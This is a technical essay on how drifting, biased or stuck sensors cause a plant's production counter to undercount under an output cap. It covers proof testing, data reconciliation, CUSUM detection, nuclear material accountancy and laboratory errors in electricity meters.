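A sensor that drifts or sticks keeps producing readings, so the record is wrong but has no gaps to reveal the fault. The excess output depends on how large the error is and how long it goes unnoticed.

### From faulty readings to missed units

Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a paper on faulty sensors in smart homes, distinguish fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from non-fail-stop faults, which leave it running but producing wrong data. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, give formulas for ten kinds of sensor failure. The most useful ones for a production count simplify as follows, where x is the true value, y is the reading and t is the time since the last calibration:

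Bias: y = x − b
Scaling: y = (1 − u)x
Drift: y = (1 − ct)x
Stuck-at: y = s

A bias is a constant offset, while scaling is a constant percentage error, like the undercount in N = L/(1 − u). Brandt and colleagues also model drift as a growing offset, but a growing percentage error is a better model for a counter, because a dirty sensor misses more units when more pass.

Suppose the example plant runs around the clock and measures its output with a conveyor scale that reports units per hour.

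| Fault | Example | True output per week under a cap of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Reads 1 unit an hour low | 7,168 |
| Scaling | Reads 3% low | 7,216 |
| Drift | Accurate at first, 3% low after a year | Rises from 7,000 to 7,216 |
| Stuck-at | Frozen at 40 units an hour | Up to 10,500 |

When a sensor has a bias, the number of units it misses depends on running time rather than output, so the percentage error is larger when production is slow. The frozen scale records 40 units an hour for all 168 hours of the week, or 6,720 units, however much the line produces, so the cap never stops the line.

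### Drift between calibrations

Drift changes so little within one seven-day window that the formula for the true count still works, with u = ct. Adding up the excess over a calibration interval T gives

excess = PT[−ln(1 − U)/U − 1] ≈ PTU/2

where P is the permitted output per year and U = cT is the undercount at the end of the interval. If the counter in the example plant drifts to 3% low in a year, the plant makes about 5,600 units too many, roughly half the excess from a constant 3% undercount.

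Because U also grows with T, doubling the interval roughly quadruples the excess in each interval. Calibrating every six months would reduce the excess to about 2,800 units a year, and skipping one yearly calibration would raise it to about 22,800 over two years.

A calibration measures today's error but not its history. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) points out that a constant offset can result from earlier drift. If technicians find a 3% undercount, and it was never larger, the past year's excess could be anywhere from close to zero to 11,300 units, depending on when the error began.

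Steady drift in a sensor's signal can also cause a sudden rise in missed units. Suppose a beam sensor detects light reflected from each unit, and the average reflection is five standard deviations above the level needed to register. If dust lowers the average by one standard deviation every three months, and the reflections follow a normal distribution, the counter misses about 0.1% of units after six months, 2.3% after nine and 16% after a year. A test count at six months would probably find nothing wrong. Measuring signal strength would reveal the problem earlier.

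### Why a faulty reading can look normal

Somebody may notice a dead beam sensor, because it makes a busy plant look idle. A scale frozen at 40 units an hour is harder to notice because production looks steady. In 2005, a stuck gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot similarly showed a constant level while the tank was filling.

In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) tested software that treats six identical readings in a row as a sign of a stuck sensor. The check works because noise normally makes successive readings differ. The software detected 99.6% of stuck sensors in simulated data, but only 62.5% when Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from a real water-circulation rig. Some of the rig's sensors gave such coarse readings that values often repeated in normal operation, so the software disabled the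 check for them. A production line that actually makes 40 units every hour would cause the same problem.

Drift is harder still to identify from a single series of readings. Each reading is the true value plus the sensor's error, so a slow fall could come from either. Klymenko proves that no test on that series alone can tell them apart if the process could really have changed that fast. In the simulations, the software detected 207 drifts from one sensor's readings but attributed only 2 of them to the sensor. With a second sensor that measured the rate of change, it correctly identified the drifting sensor in 198 of 213 cases. Klymenko designed both the software and the test, so these rates may be too favorable, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

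A sudden error can be easier to recognise, because the reading may jump faster than the process can change. This clue is less useful on a production line, because the line can stop within seconds and an abrupt fall in the count could be real.

### How feedback hides a biased sensor

If the controller acts on the faulty reading, the reading may not change. Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer*, simulated a device that uses electric current to make hydrogen from water. Its hydrogen output is proportional to the current, so the controller meets a production target by holding the measured current at a set value. In one simulation, the current sensor began to read 4 amperes low. The controller brought the measured current back to its target, which left the true current 4 amperes too high. By the paper's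 formula, the device would then make about 0.4 grams more hydrogen an hour.

A 3% undercount in the example plant would likewise leave the recorded count on target, but at full speed the line would run for about 115.5 hours a week instead of 112. Ait Ziane and colleagues use a similar clue to find the fault, comparing the measured current with the control signal needed to produce it. Their method detected the sudden errors almost at once, but they set it to look for errors of at least 0.5 amperes and did not test slow drift.

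Sensor errors don't always do this much damage. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a building that increases its ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches a threshold. With eight times the normal sensor drift, 7% of the controller's decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect readings, up from 2.6%. Air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

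The drift in that simulation was random, so readings could be too high or too low. A counter whose errors evened out over a week would also do little harm to a weekly cap. But a dirty sensor mostly misses units, so its undercount grows over the week.

### Dangerous failures and proof tests

Engineers who design protective instruments, such as devices that stop tanks from overfilling, have long had to plan for hidden faults. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

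In this theory, a safe failure stops the plant unnecessarily, while a dangerous failure prevents the device from stopping the plant when it should. For a production cap, an overcount is a safe failure and an undercount is a dangerous one. Dangerous failures are "detected" if the equipment's diagnostics find them. Undetected ones stay hidden until a real emergency or a proof test, which is a deliberate check of whether the device still works. One proof test for a counter is to send 100 units past it and check that it counts 100.

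Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between proof tests. If failures are rare, the chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is about λt. The average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

This average is normally called the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the average share of time the device spends in a failed state.

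With 0.02 undetected dangerous failures a year and yearly tests, the result is 0.01, or 3.65 days a year. A failure rate of 0.02 a year is plausible for industrial equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand use 0.0175 in one example, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) uses about 0.0044 for a pressure sensor. Neither figure comes from production counters, which may fail more often in a dusty factory.

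The average doesn't show that failures are rare but long. In most years the counter doesn't fail, but when it does, the failure lasts half the test interval on average. If the failure lets the example plant run at full speed, the plant makes 500 units too many each day.

| Time between tests | Average share of time failed | Average length of a failure | Average excess per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
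| 1 year | 1% | 6 months | 91,000 units |
| 1 month | 0.08% | 15 days | 7,600 units |
| 1 week | 0.02% | 3.5 days | 1,750 units |

With yearly tests, the average excess is 0.02 × 91,000, or about 1,800 units a year, a third of the excess from the 3% yearly drift. A reliability calculation can easily leave drift out, because someone must first decide how large an error counts as a dangerous failure.

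These figures assume that a proof test finds every fault. A test with 100 units has a 95% chance of revealing a 3% undercount, but only a 63% chance of revealing a 1% undercount. If the technician spaces the units out neatly, the test also says nothing about touching units. The 61508 Association gives a formula for imperfect tests:

share of time failed = pλT/2 + (1 − p)λT₂/2

Here p is the share of failures that the test can reveal, and T₂ is the time until someone restores the device to as-new condition. If the yearly test reveals 90% of failures and the plant replaces the counter every ten years, the result is 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019, almost twice the earlier figure.

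### Where "on demand" fits a cap badly

The theory was developed for devices needed only in rare emergencies, whereas a binding output cap needs a correct count all the time. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the λT/2 formula to devices needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as they undergo proof tests.

For devices in constant use, IEC 61508 uses the frequency of dangerous failures instead. Rausand and Lundteigen show in *Calculation of PFH* that for a single device this is roughly λ, or 0.02 a year in the example, however often the plant tests it. The measure suits a railway signal, where a wrong green light can quickly cause a crash. An undercount causes harm gradually, so the length of the failure matters too. λT/2 is still useful for a cap because it gives the share of time failed, even though "on demand" is the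 wrong description.

Real emergencies also reveal failures in many protective devices. For example, a tank overflows if its overfill protection fails. An undercount gives no such sign. A broken stop action is easier to notice than an undercount, because a working counter usually shows the total climbing past 7,000.

### Two sensors and common causes

A second counter helps if either counter can stop the line, because the cap then fails only when both counters fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3. In the example this average is 0.00013, about 1/75 of the average for one counter.

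But a single event can disable both counters. The same dust may cover both lenses, or both may use the same power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write β for its share of the failure rate. With β = 10%, the average becomes

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.00011 + 0.00100 ≈ 0.0011

The second counter now reduces the risk of the cap failing only by a factor of nine, and common causes account for 90% of the remaining risk. A third counter that could also stop the line would lower the risk only to about 0.0010. Reducing β to 2%, perhaps by using a different type of sensor with its own power supply, would lower it to 0.0003 with just two counters.

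Some plants use three sensors and act on the majority, so that one sensor overcounting can't halt the line by itself. However, the average share of time failed rises slightly, to 0.0013. The 61508 Association notes that the standard increases β by half for this arrangement, which would raise the figure to about 0.0018.

Common-cause failures also last longer. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows that when two devices fail independently, both are out of action at once for an average of a third of the test interval. A common-cause failure disables both for an average of half the interval, as long as the failure of a single device lasts.

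The calculation covers only random hardware failures. If two beam counters both count touching units as one, both will undercount from the day they are installed, and no failure rate includes that error.

### What fail-safe signals can catch

Fail-safe design is meant to make a fault stop the plant instead of staying hidden. One method is a heartbeat, a message that a device sends at fixed intervals. If several messages don't arrive, the cap logic stops the line. Engineers can also wire the system so that a broken cable or a dead power supply has the same effect as reaching the limit.

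In *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection*, Oun, Das and colleagues (2026) connected a real controller to a simulated water tank and made the level sensor's signal drop to zero for about a minute at a time. The controller let the water rise past its upper limit, and the tank overflowed. Many industrial sensors make this kind of failure detectable by sending 4 milliamperes for a reading of zero, so that no current at all means a fault.

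A lost signal is harder to recognise with a pulse counter, because a dead sensor and an empty belt both produce no pulses. The cap logic can check for pulses while the motor is running. In the example plant, stopping the line when the motor has run for ten minutes without a pulse would limit the undercount from a dead sensor to about 10 units. This rule would also stop the line whenever the belt ran empty for ten minutes, which gives operators a reason to lengthen the delay.

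None of these methods catches a sensor that works but gives a plausible wrong value. Oun and colleagues also subtracted a constant from the level readings in three trials of less than 90 seconds each, and the tank overflowed in one of them. Their detector raised an alarm every time because it compares the spread of recent readings with the largest spread seen in normal operation, but a slow drift could pass that check. Range limits don't help much either because, as Brandt and colleagues point out, faulty readings can stay within the valid range. A counter that misses 3% of units in the example plant would still send its heartbeat on time and register about 1,455 pulses on a full day's run.

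## What independent measurements can detect in principle

Units that a counter misses still use feedstock and electricity, and most eventually leave the plant in cartons. Comparing the count with the amounts of feedstock, electricity and cartons used can reveal an undercount. The smallest undercount a comparison can reveal depends on how accurately each amount converts into units.

### Three checks on one count

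In a week when the example plant records 7,000 units but makes 7,216, it uses 14,432 kg of feedstock. At an average of 2.00 kg per unit, that is enough for 7,216 units, or 216 more than the count. The amount used per unit varies a little, so suppose the feedstock estimate has a standard deviation of 1.1%, or about 79 units. The discrepancy is then about 2.7 standard deviations. With an accurate counter, chance would produce an excess that large in only about one week in 300.

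Electricity use is a much weaker check, because heating, cooling and idle machines use power whether or not the line is producing. If the electricity estimate has a standard deviation of 6%, or 433 units, the same discrepancy is only 0.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large in about three weeks out of ten.

The plant can also work out its output from the warehouse:

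output = shipments + closing stock − opening stock

If each stock check has a standard deviation of 35 units, the difference between two checks has a standard deviation of about 50 units (35 × √2). If the shipping records are exact, the discrepancy is 4.3 standard deviations.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* has a simple model of how such checks combine. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the precision of a check is 1 divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the precisions of independent checks add up. The chance of missing an error of size b is

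m = Φ(a − b√I)

where I is the total precision, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a sets the false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, a = 1.645.

| Check | Standard deviation | Size of the discrepancy | Chance of missing it in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedstock | 79 units | 2.7 standard deviations | 14% |
| Electricity | 433 units | 0.5 | 87% |
| Shipments and stock | 50 units | 4.3 | 0.4% |
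| All three | 42 units | 5.1 | 0.02% |

Electricity contributes only about 1% of the total precision. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a test without one could catch every undercount by raising an alarm every week. At a false-alarm rate of 5% a week, the plant would have two or three false alarms a year.

### Data reconciliation

Chemical plants have the same problem on a larger scale. They have many flow meters, and the readings never quite agree. Data reconciliation adjusts the readings to satisfy known balances, such as the rule that what flows into a pipe junction must flow out. According to Greg Stanley and Associates, a process-control consultancy, the field began with a 1961 paper in which Kuehn and Davidson solved the case of linear balances.

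Let y be the list of measurements and x the list of true values. Each row of a matrix A describes one balance, so that

Ax = 0

For a pipe that splits in two, the row is (1, −1, −1), meaning that the inflow minus the two outflows is zero. Reconciliation looks for the values of x that obey every balance while staying as close as possible to the measurements. It minimises

(y − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − x)

where V contains the variances of the measurement errors. Dividing by the variances means that accurate instruments get small adjustments and poor ones get large adjustments. The solution is

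x̂ = y − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

The product r = Ay contains the residuals, or the amounts by which the raw measurements break each balance. If the measurements contain only normal random errors, the quantity

χ² = rᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹r

follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. A value too large for chance suggests that something else is wrong.

Suppose the engineers at the example plant believe that the counter is accurate to 10 units. Comparing it with the feedstock estimate gives χ² = 216²/(10² + 79²) = 7.4, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test detects a problem. But the reconciled output is only 7,003 units, because the formula attributes almost all of the discrepancy to the less accurate feedstock estimate. Using that figure for the cap would barely reduce the undercount.

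Stanley (1982), in *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control*, calls this "smearing" a gross error over all the estimates, and warns that the sizes of the adjustments don't reveal which instrument is at fault. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that reconciliation assumes no systematic errors, so engineers need to find and remove gross errors first.

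### Finding the faulty measurement

With only two measurements, the test can't distinguish a low-reading counter from a high-reading feedstock scale. A third measurement can settle the question. One way is to leave out each measurement in turn and check whether the other two agree.

| Measurement left out | χ² for the rest | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 5.99 |
| Counter | 0 | 3.84 |
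| Feedstock | 17.9 | 3.84 |
| Shipments and stock | 7.4 | 3.84 |

Only leaving out the counter removes the conflict, so the counter is probably at fault. With real data, random errors would keep the value from being exactly zero. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* uses the maximum power measurement test, which does a similar job by scoring each measurement. Concluding that the counter is at fault assumes there is only one fault. If the feedstock scale and the shipping records both read 3% high, the same table would wrongly point to the counter.

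A leak can make a balance's residual nonzero even when every instrument is accurate. In the notation above, an error of size b in measurement j changes the residuals by b times column j of A, while a leak changes only the residual for the balance where it occurs. If a measurement appears in just one balance, its error and a leak there have the same effect on the residuals.

If the counter is correct at 7,000 units and 432 kg of feedstock spills, the feedstock balance is off by 216 units, just as it would be with a 3% undercount. The warehouse balance separates the two cases, because shipments and stock agree with the counter after a spill but with the feedstock balance after an undercount.

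Warehouse records can be used to distinguish uncounted production from spilled feedstock only if the uncounted units pass through those records. If 216 units leave by a route with neither a counter nor a shipping record, the plant has used feedstock for 7,216 units, while the counter and the warehouse records both show 7,000. Spilling enough feedstock for 216 units would produce the same figures, so no statistical test on them can tell the two cases apart. Someone would have to weigh the waste or find the unrecorded route.

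Reconciliation software can also introduce errors. In the chemical plant where Stanley worked, some flow meters kept showing a flow after one of two parallel towers had shut down. Stanley let several key variables "vote" on whether the equipment was running, and set its flow to zero if the majority indicated a shutdown. This is sensible for controlling a tower, but under a production cap, a wrong vote would record a running line's output as zero.

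### Random errors and wrong conversion factors

The feedstock figure of 1.1% could have two quite different causes. The amount used per unit may vary from week to week, or the 2.00 kg conversion factor may be wrong. Random variation averages out over time, while a wrong conversion factor gives the same error every week. If r is the standard deviation of the weekly random error and s is the uncertainty in the factor, the average over n weeks has a standard deviation of

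√(r²/n + s²)

The difference is large after a year. These are the sizes of the discrepancy from a 3% undercount, in standard deviations:

| Check | After one week | After a year, if all the uncertainty is random | After a year, if it is all in the conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedstock | 2.7 | 19.7 | 2.7 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Even electricity bills will eventually reveal the undercount if the uncertainty in the output estimate is random, because random errors average out over many bills. More bills do not reduce uncertainty in the factor used to convert electricity use to output, because every estimate uses the same factor.

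Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, separate random from systematic errors for this reason. They also describe "dark uncertainty", which appears when real measurements disagree by more than an analysis of each known source of error predicts. A plant that took its 1.1% from the scale's data sheet could underestimate its error in the same way. It would be safer to base the figure on the differences the plant finds when it weighs feedstock and counts units by hand.

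A conversion factor can also change without anyone doing anything wrong. If the controller learns to reduce waste, cutting feedstock use from 2.00 kg to 1.94 kg per unit, the plant can make 7,216 units from 14,000 kg. At the old factor, 14,000 kg converts to 7,000 units, so the feedstock check would not detect an undercount of 216 units. Fisheries use a similar factor, the recovery rate, to convert processed fish into whole weight, and its value has led to disputes.

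Calculating the factor from the faulty count is an even easier mistake to make. Dividing 14,432 kg by 7,000 recorded units gives 2.06 kg per unit. If an engineer adopts this figure because it "fits the plant data," feedstock and count will agree from then on, even though the count is still wrong.

The warehouse check avoids most of this, since the only conversion it needs is 50 units per carton. It also improves over longer periods. Each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so errors in the intermediate stock checks cancel out. After a year, the stock term is still uncertain by only about 50 units, while the missing output has grown to about 11,000. This assumes that the shipping records are complete.

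### Detecting a small loss over many weeks

If an undercount is too small to stand out in one week, a sequential test can add up the evidence. The best known is Page's test, also called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* gives the formula

Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0)

where yᵢ is the latest discrepancy in standard deviations. The test raises an alarm when P exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary random errors from building up, and the zero prevents a run of low discrepancies from hiding a later loss. Sandia's rule of thumb is to set k at half the loss that the test should detect. For the electricity check, the 3% undercount gives an average y of 0.5, so k is 0.25.

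A standard approximation gives the average number of weeks before an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average value of y minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For false alarms, the average of y is zero and Δ is −0.25. With the 3% undercount, Δ is +0.25.

| Rule for the electricity check | Average time to detect the undercount | Average time between false alarms | Excess output before detection |
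|---|---|---|---|
| Any one week above 3 standard deviations | 161 weeks | 741 weeks | 35,000 units |
| Page's test, h = 8 | 29 weeks | 738 weeks | 6,200 units |
| Page's test, h = 5 | 17 weeks | 142 weeks | 3,700 units |

With h = 8, Page's test detects the undercount more than five times as fast as the simple rule, with almost the same rate of false alarms (one every 14 years). Lowering h to 5 shortens detection by another 12 weeks but raises the false alarm rate to about one every three years. With feedstock measurements, even the simple rule would detect the undercount in less than three weeks on average.

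All these figures assume the errors are random and independent from week to week. If the electricity factor were wrong by 3%, Page's test could raise an alarm about an accurate counter after 29 weeks on average. If the error went the other way, the test would not detect a 3% undercount.

The warehouse figures also violate the independence assumption. If staff overcount the closing stock by 40 units, this week's output looks 40 too high and next week's looks 40 too low. Nuclear accountants usually apply Page's test only after transforming the data to remove this kind of correlation.

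The best value of k is small for slow losses and large for sudden ones. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, therefore judged several sequential tests on both expected detection time and the chance of catching an abrupt loss. Sandia National Laboratories suggests that a plant might run two versions of Page's test side by side.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes a result by Avenhaus and Jaech about slow losses whose pattern is unknown. For a fixed period and false-alarm rate, one balance over the whole period gives the best chance of detection. Splitting the year into weeks, or the plant into smaller areas, can't improve that chance and may reduce it. Weekly balances are still useful because they can reveal a loss before the year is over and narrow down when it began. For this reason, *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material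 Accounting* favours judging frequent balances with tests that give a result each time new data arrives.

### How much plutonium could go missing

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect whether anyone has removed plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants. Its basic quantity is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

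MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, MUF would be zero. In practice, measurement errors make it vary, so inspectors compare it with its standard deviation. For a plant with one input I, one output O and inventories C₀ and C₁, and with the same relative errors everywhere, Sandia's formula simplifies to

σ² = (I² + O²)(δR² + δS²) + (C₀² + C₁²)δR² + (C₁ − C₀)²δS²

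where δR is the random error and δS is the systematic error. If the inventory is the same size at both ends of the period, its systematic error cancels, because the same instrument misreads both by the same amount. The systematic errors in the inputs and outputs don't cancel in this formula, and they grow with everything that passes through the plant.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT worked out what this meant for a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula as

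E = 3.29 δA

where δ is the relative measurement uncertainty, A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between inventories, and E is the loss that inspectors can expect to detect. The 3.29 is twice 1.645. Setting the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations limits false alarms to 5%, and the loss has to be another 1.645 above that to trigger the alarm 95% of the time.

For a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, Miller's result was 246 kg of plutonium. That is enough for more than 30 bombs, by the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. A smaller loss might still trigger the alarm, but the chance falls quickly. By the same formula, a loss of 8 kg has about a 6% chance of triggering it, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

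For the example plant, E is 260 units a week with the feedstock check and about 1,400 with the electricity check. The 3% undercount is smaller than both values.

The IAEA's advisers recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detection with fewer than 5% false alarms. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) explains that the agency couldn't achieve this for a loss of 8 kg and adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more losses but also cause more false alarms, and operators who get too many may ignore them or switch the system off. Lyman thought that the September 11 attacks had made the public more willing to accept false alarms in return for security.

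### Replies to Miller

James Lovett, a former IAEA official, gave a more hopeful estimate the same year in Physics and Society (1990). He agreed that the safeguards then in use were ineffective, but thought the main obstacles were political. He considered an uncertainty of 0.3% achievable, which would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 75 kg even with one inventory a year.

Lovett expected more from near-real-time accountancy. Most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant sits in storage tanks between process steps, so operators can estimate the inventory every few days from the volume and concentration in each tank, without stopping the plant. He cited an estimate by Gupta and Bicking that such a system, with a 1% measurement uncertainty, could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year.

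A tenfold improvement over Miller's figure seems to conflict with the result of Avenhaus and Jaech. Part of the explanation may be that Page's test, as Lovett describes it, looks for a change in the trend of MUF. Comparing a plant with its own past cancels any constant measurement error, but also any loss that has been there from the start. A production counter that has missed 3% of units since it was installed would pass such a test.

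Fifteen years later, Lyman found little progress. The expected measurement uncertainty at reprocessing plants was still 1%. A full physical inventory took about a week, so weekly inventories were impossible, and estimates made while the plant was running were limited by the accuracy of the instruments. New detectors worked well on clean material but poorly on contaminated waste. Lyman also pointed to the THORP plant in Britain, where a large leak went unnoticed for months even though the plant's operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. Kuperman and colleagues repeated much of this criticism in 2014, and noted that the agency had come to rely more on seals and cameras.

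A large MUF is also hard to interpret. Plutonium powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks, and some ends up in waste that is difficult to measure. An audit published in 2005 found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, the site that includes THORP. The operator said the figure didn't mean anyone had removed any plutonium. No one could confirm or refute this from the audit figure alone.

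A production cap is easier to verify in some ways, because units are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, and few plants would need to detect a loss of 0.1%. But it can create a similar bad incentive. Lovett reports that in the mid-1980s the IAEA chose not to tighten its goal as instruments improved, because tightening it would have penalised operators for measuring well. Under a cap, if the alarm threshold is a fixed number of standard deviations, a plant gains from poor instruments, since it can exceed the limit by more before the alarm goes off. A regulator could avoid this by specifying the smallest undercount that the plant must be able to detect.

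### Errors that agree

Every one of these tests looks for inconsistency. If b is a set of errors for which Ab = 0, then

A(y + b) = Ay

so the residuals stay the same, no matter how large the errors are. Suppose the example plant makes 216 units off the books each week. If its records also leave out the 432 kg of feedstock, the 1,080 kWh of electricity and the shipments, all the balances close. More data and better statistics don't help, because the records describe a perfectly possible plant that made 7,000 units.

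Nuclear inspectors deal with this by measuring some items themselves. Bonner and colleagues describe how inspectors select items at random and compare their own readings with the operator's. Suppose the example plant gets 100 deliveries of feedstock and reports false weights for 10 of them. An inspector who reweighs 20 deliveries at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 10.

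The inspector can then combine both sets of figures. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* uses a statistic called MUF − D, where D is the sum of the differences between the operator's and the inspector's measurements. If the example plant reports 14,000 kg of feedstock and 7,000 units, MUF is zero. If the inspector finds that the feedstock weighed 14,432 kg, D is −432 kg, so the 432 kg that the falsified records removed from MUF appears in MUF − D. The paper also allows for operators who falsify a whole sequence of balances to keep them consistent with each other.

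Random sampling helps only with material the inspector knows about. A delivery missing from the records can't be selected. Detecting it would require other evidence, such as the supplier's sales records or a camera at the gate.

### What independence requires

If the counter misses a share u of true output N, and a check misses a share v, the discrepancy between them is

(u − v)N

If a fault causes the counter to miss 3% of units and the feedstock check to miss 2%, the discrepancy is only about 72 units, or 0.9 standard deviations. If both miss 3%, there is no discrepancy. A check is therefore useful only to the extent that whatever lowers the count does not also affect the check.

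Errors that several checks share also limit what they can achieve together. If n checks have the same standard deviation σ, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

Ten independent checks with an uncertainty of 1.1% each would have a combined uncertainty of 0.35%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty would be 0.82%, and adding more checks could not reduce it below 0.78%.

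Independent sensors need to use different physical principles, such as a beam and a scale, so that touching units don't cause the same error in both. They also need separate power supplies. If one circuit feeds both the counter and the scale but not the line, a blown fuse makes both record zero while production continues, and comparing their readings doesn't reveal the fault.

Two good sensors can still produce the same error if their readings pass through the same computer. Software that discards four hours of records from both would leave the weekly totals too low but consistent with each other. A wrong clock could assign readings from both to the wrong week. The remedy is to store the readings separately and occasionally compare each total with the instrument's own display.

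Custody of the records matters because a person or program that can edit all of them can make them agree. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, according to Lyman, the IAEA had to share a laboratory with the operator to save money, which created a risk of tampering. The team that designed the safeguards there said the most important factor in their success was full cooperation from everyone involved. A cap has to work without such cooperation, so at least one check should come from somebody who loses money if the figure is too low, such as the power company or the feedstock supplier. Even this check can fail if the supplier agrees to sell some material without recording the sale.

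The conversion factors must also be established independently of the automated count. Engineers could run the line for an hour, count the units by hand, weigh the feedstock, and repeat the test whenever the recipe, product or control software changes. If the trial covers 60 units and feedstock use varies by 5% from one unit to the next, it measures average feedstock use per unit to within about 0.65%. Measuring it to within 0.3% would take about 280 units.

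## Laboratory and simulation tests of sensors and meters

The instruments used to cross-check a production count can also be wrong. In a laboratory or simulation, researchers know the true value, so they can measure the size and direction of a reading's error.

### Electricity meters and dimmed lamps

Older electricity meters record consumption with a spinning metal disc, while electronic meters, including smart meters, calculate it from samples of voltage and current. Some Dutch households complained of higher bills after switching to an electronic meter, so Frank Leferink, Cees Keyer and Anton Melentjev tested some of these meters in a laboratory and published the results in IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine (2016).

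In its largest experiment, the team wired nine electronic meters, made between 2004 and 2014, in series with a disc meter. All nine agreed with the disc meter to within 3%, whether the load was an 1,800 W heater or a set of 30 compact fluorescent and 20 LED lamps. The team then put the lamps on a dimmer, which switches the current on partway through each half-cycle of the mains supply. At 90° it switches on halfway through, and at 135° three quarters of the way.

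| Type of current sensor | Meters | Error at 90° | Error at 135° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coil | 5 | +28% to +64% | +475% to +582% |
| Hall sensor (one confirmed, one suspected) | 2 | −25% to −28% | −31% to −32% |
| Shunt resistor (one confirmed, one suspected) | 2 | 0% to +1% | −6% to 0% |

The signal from a Rogowski coil depends on how fast the current changes, so the meter has to add up the signal over time to calculate the current. Leferink's team thinks that sudden jumps in current overloaded the electronics that do this. The manufacturers supplied no documentation to confirm it, but another test supports it. When the team added a choke, which slows changes in current, the current at 90° rose about eight times more slowly and the errors fell below 3%.

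The same meter can read too high or too low. In an earlier test on a laboratory power supply, one of the Rogowski meters read 52% low with the dimmer at 90° and 169% high at 135°. On the ordinary mains, with the same kinds of lamps and the dimmer at 90°, it read 60% high. No single correction factor could fix all these errors. Several single-phase meters that the team tested separately stayed within their specifications, even with dimmed lamps.

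### Replies from industry and metrologists

Industry groups objected that the test was unrealistic. BEAMA's *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017) presents the position of ESMIG, a European smart-metering association, that the interference far exceeded EU limits for household equipment. *Messgenauigkeit Smart Meter*, from the German electrical industry's association ZVEI, called the test flawed and unrealistic. Keyer defended the set-up in a University of Twente announcement, pointing out that it used a dimmer and 50 bulbs, while an average household has 47 bulbs. But few households would put nearly all their bulbs on one dimmer.

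Measurement specialists repeated the work with better equipment. According to *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors*, VSL, the Dutch national metrology institute, got similar results with a wider range of meters. To find out whether such errors could happen outside a laboratory, van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, recorded the current at homes and businesses, including a livestock farm and an ice cream parlour, and replayed the recordings to 16 meters from ten manufacturers. They measured the true energy to within 0.2%, so their results didn't depend on a disc meter.

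They agreed with the critics that the dimmed lamps were "rather extreme and hypothetical". But some recordings from real sites caused errors of several hundred percent, including in meters that had passed the existing interference tests. In a few cases a meter registered nothing for half an hour, which the paper treats as an error of −100%. EMPIR, the European research programme that funded the work, explains in its *Publishable Summary* (2021) that certification tests use one pure frequency at a time, while modern appliances draw current in sharp pulses.

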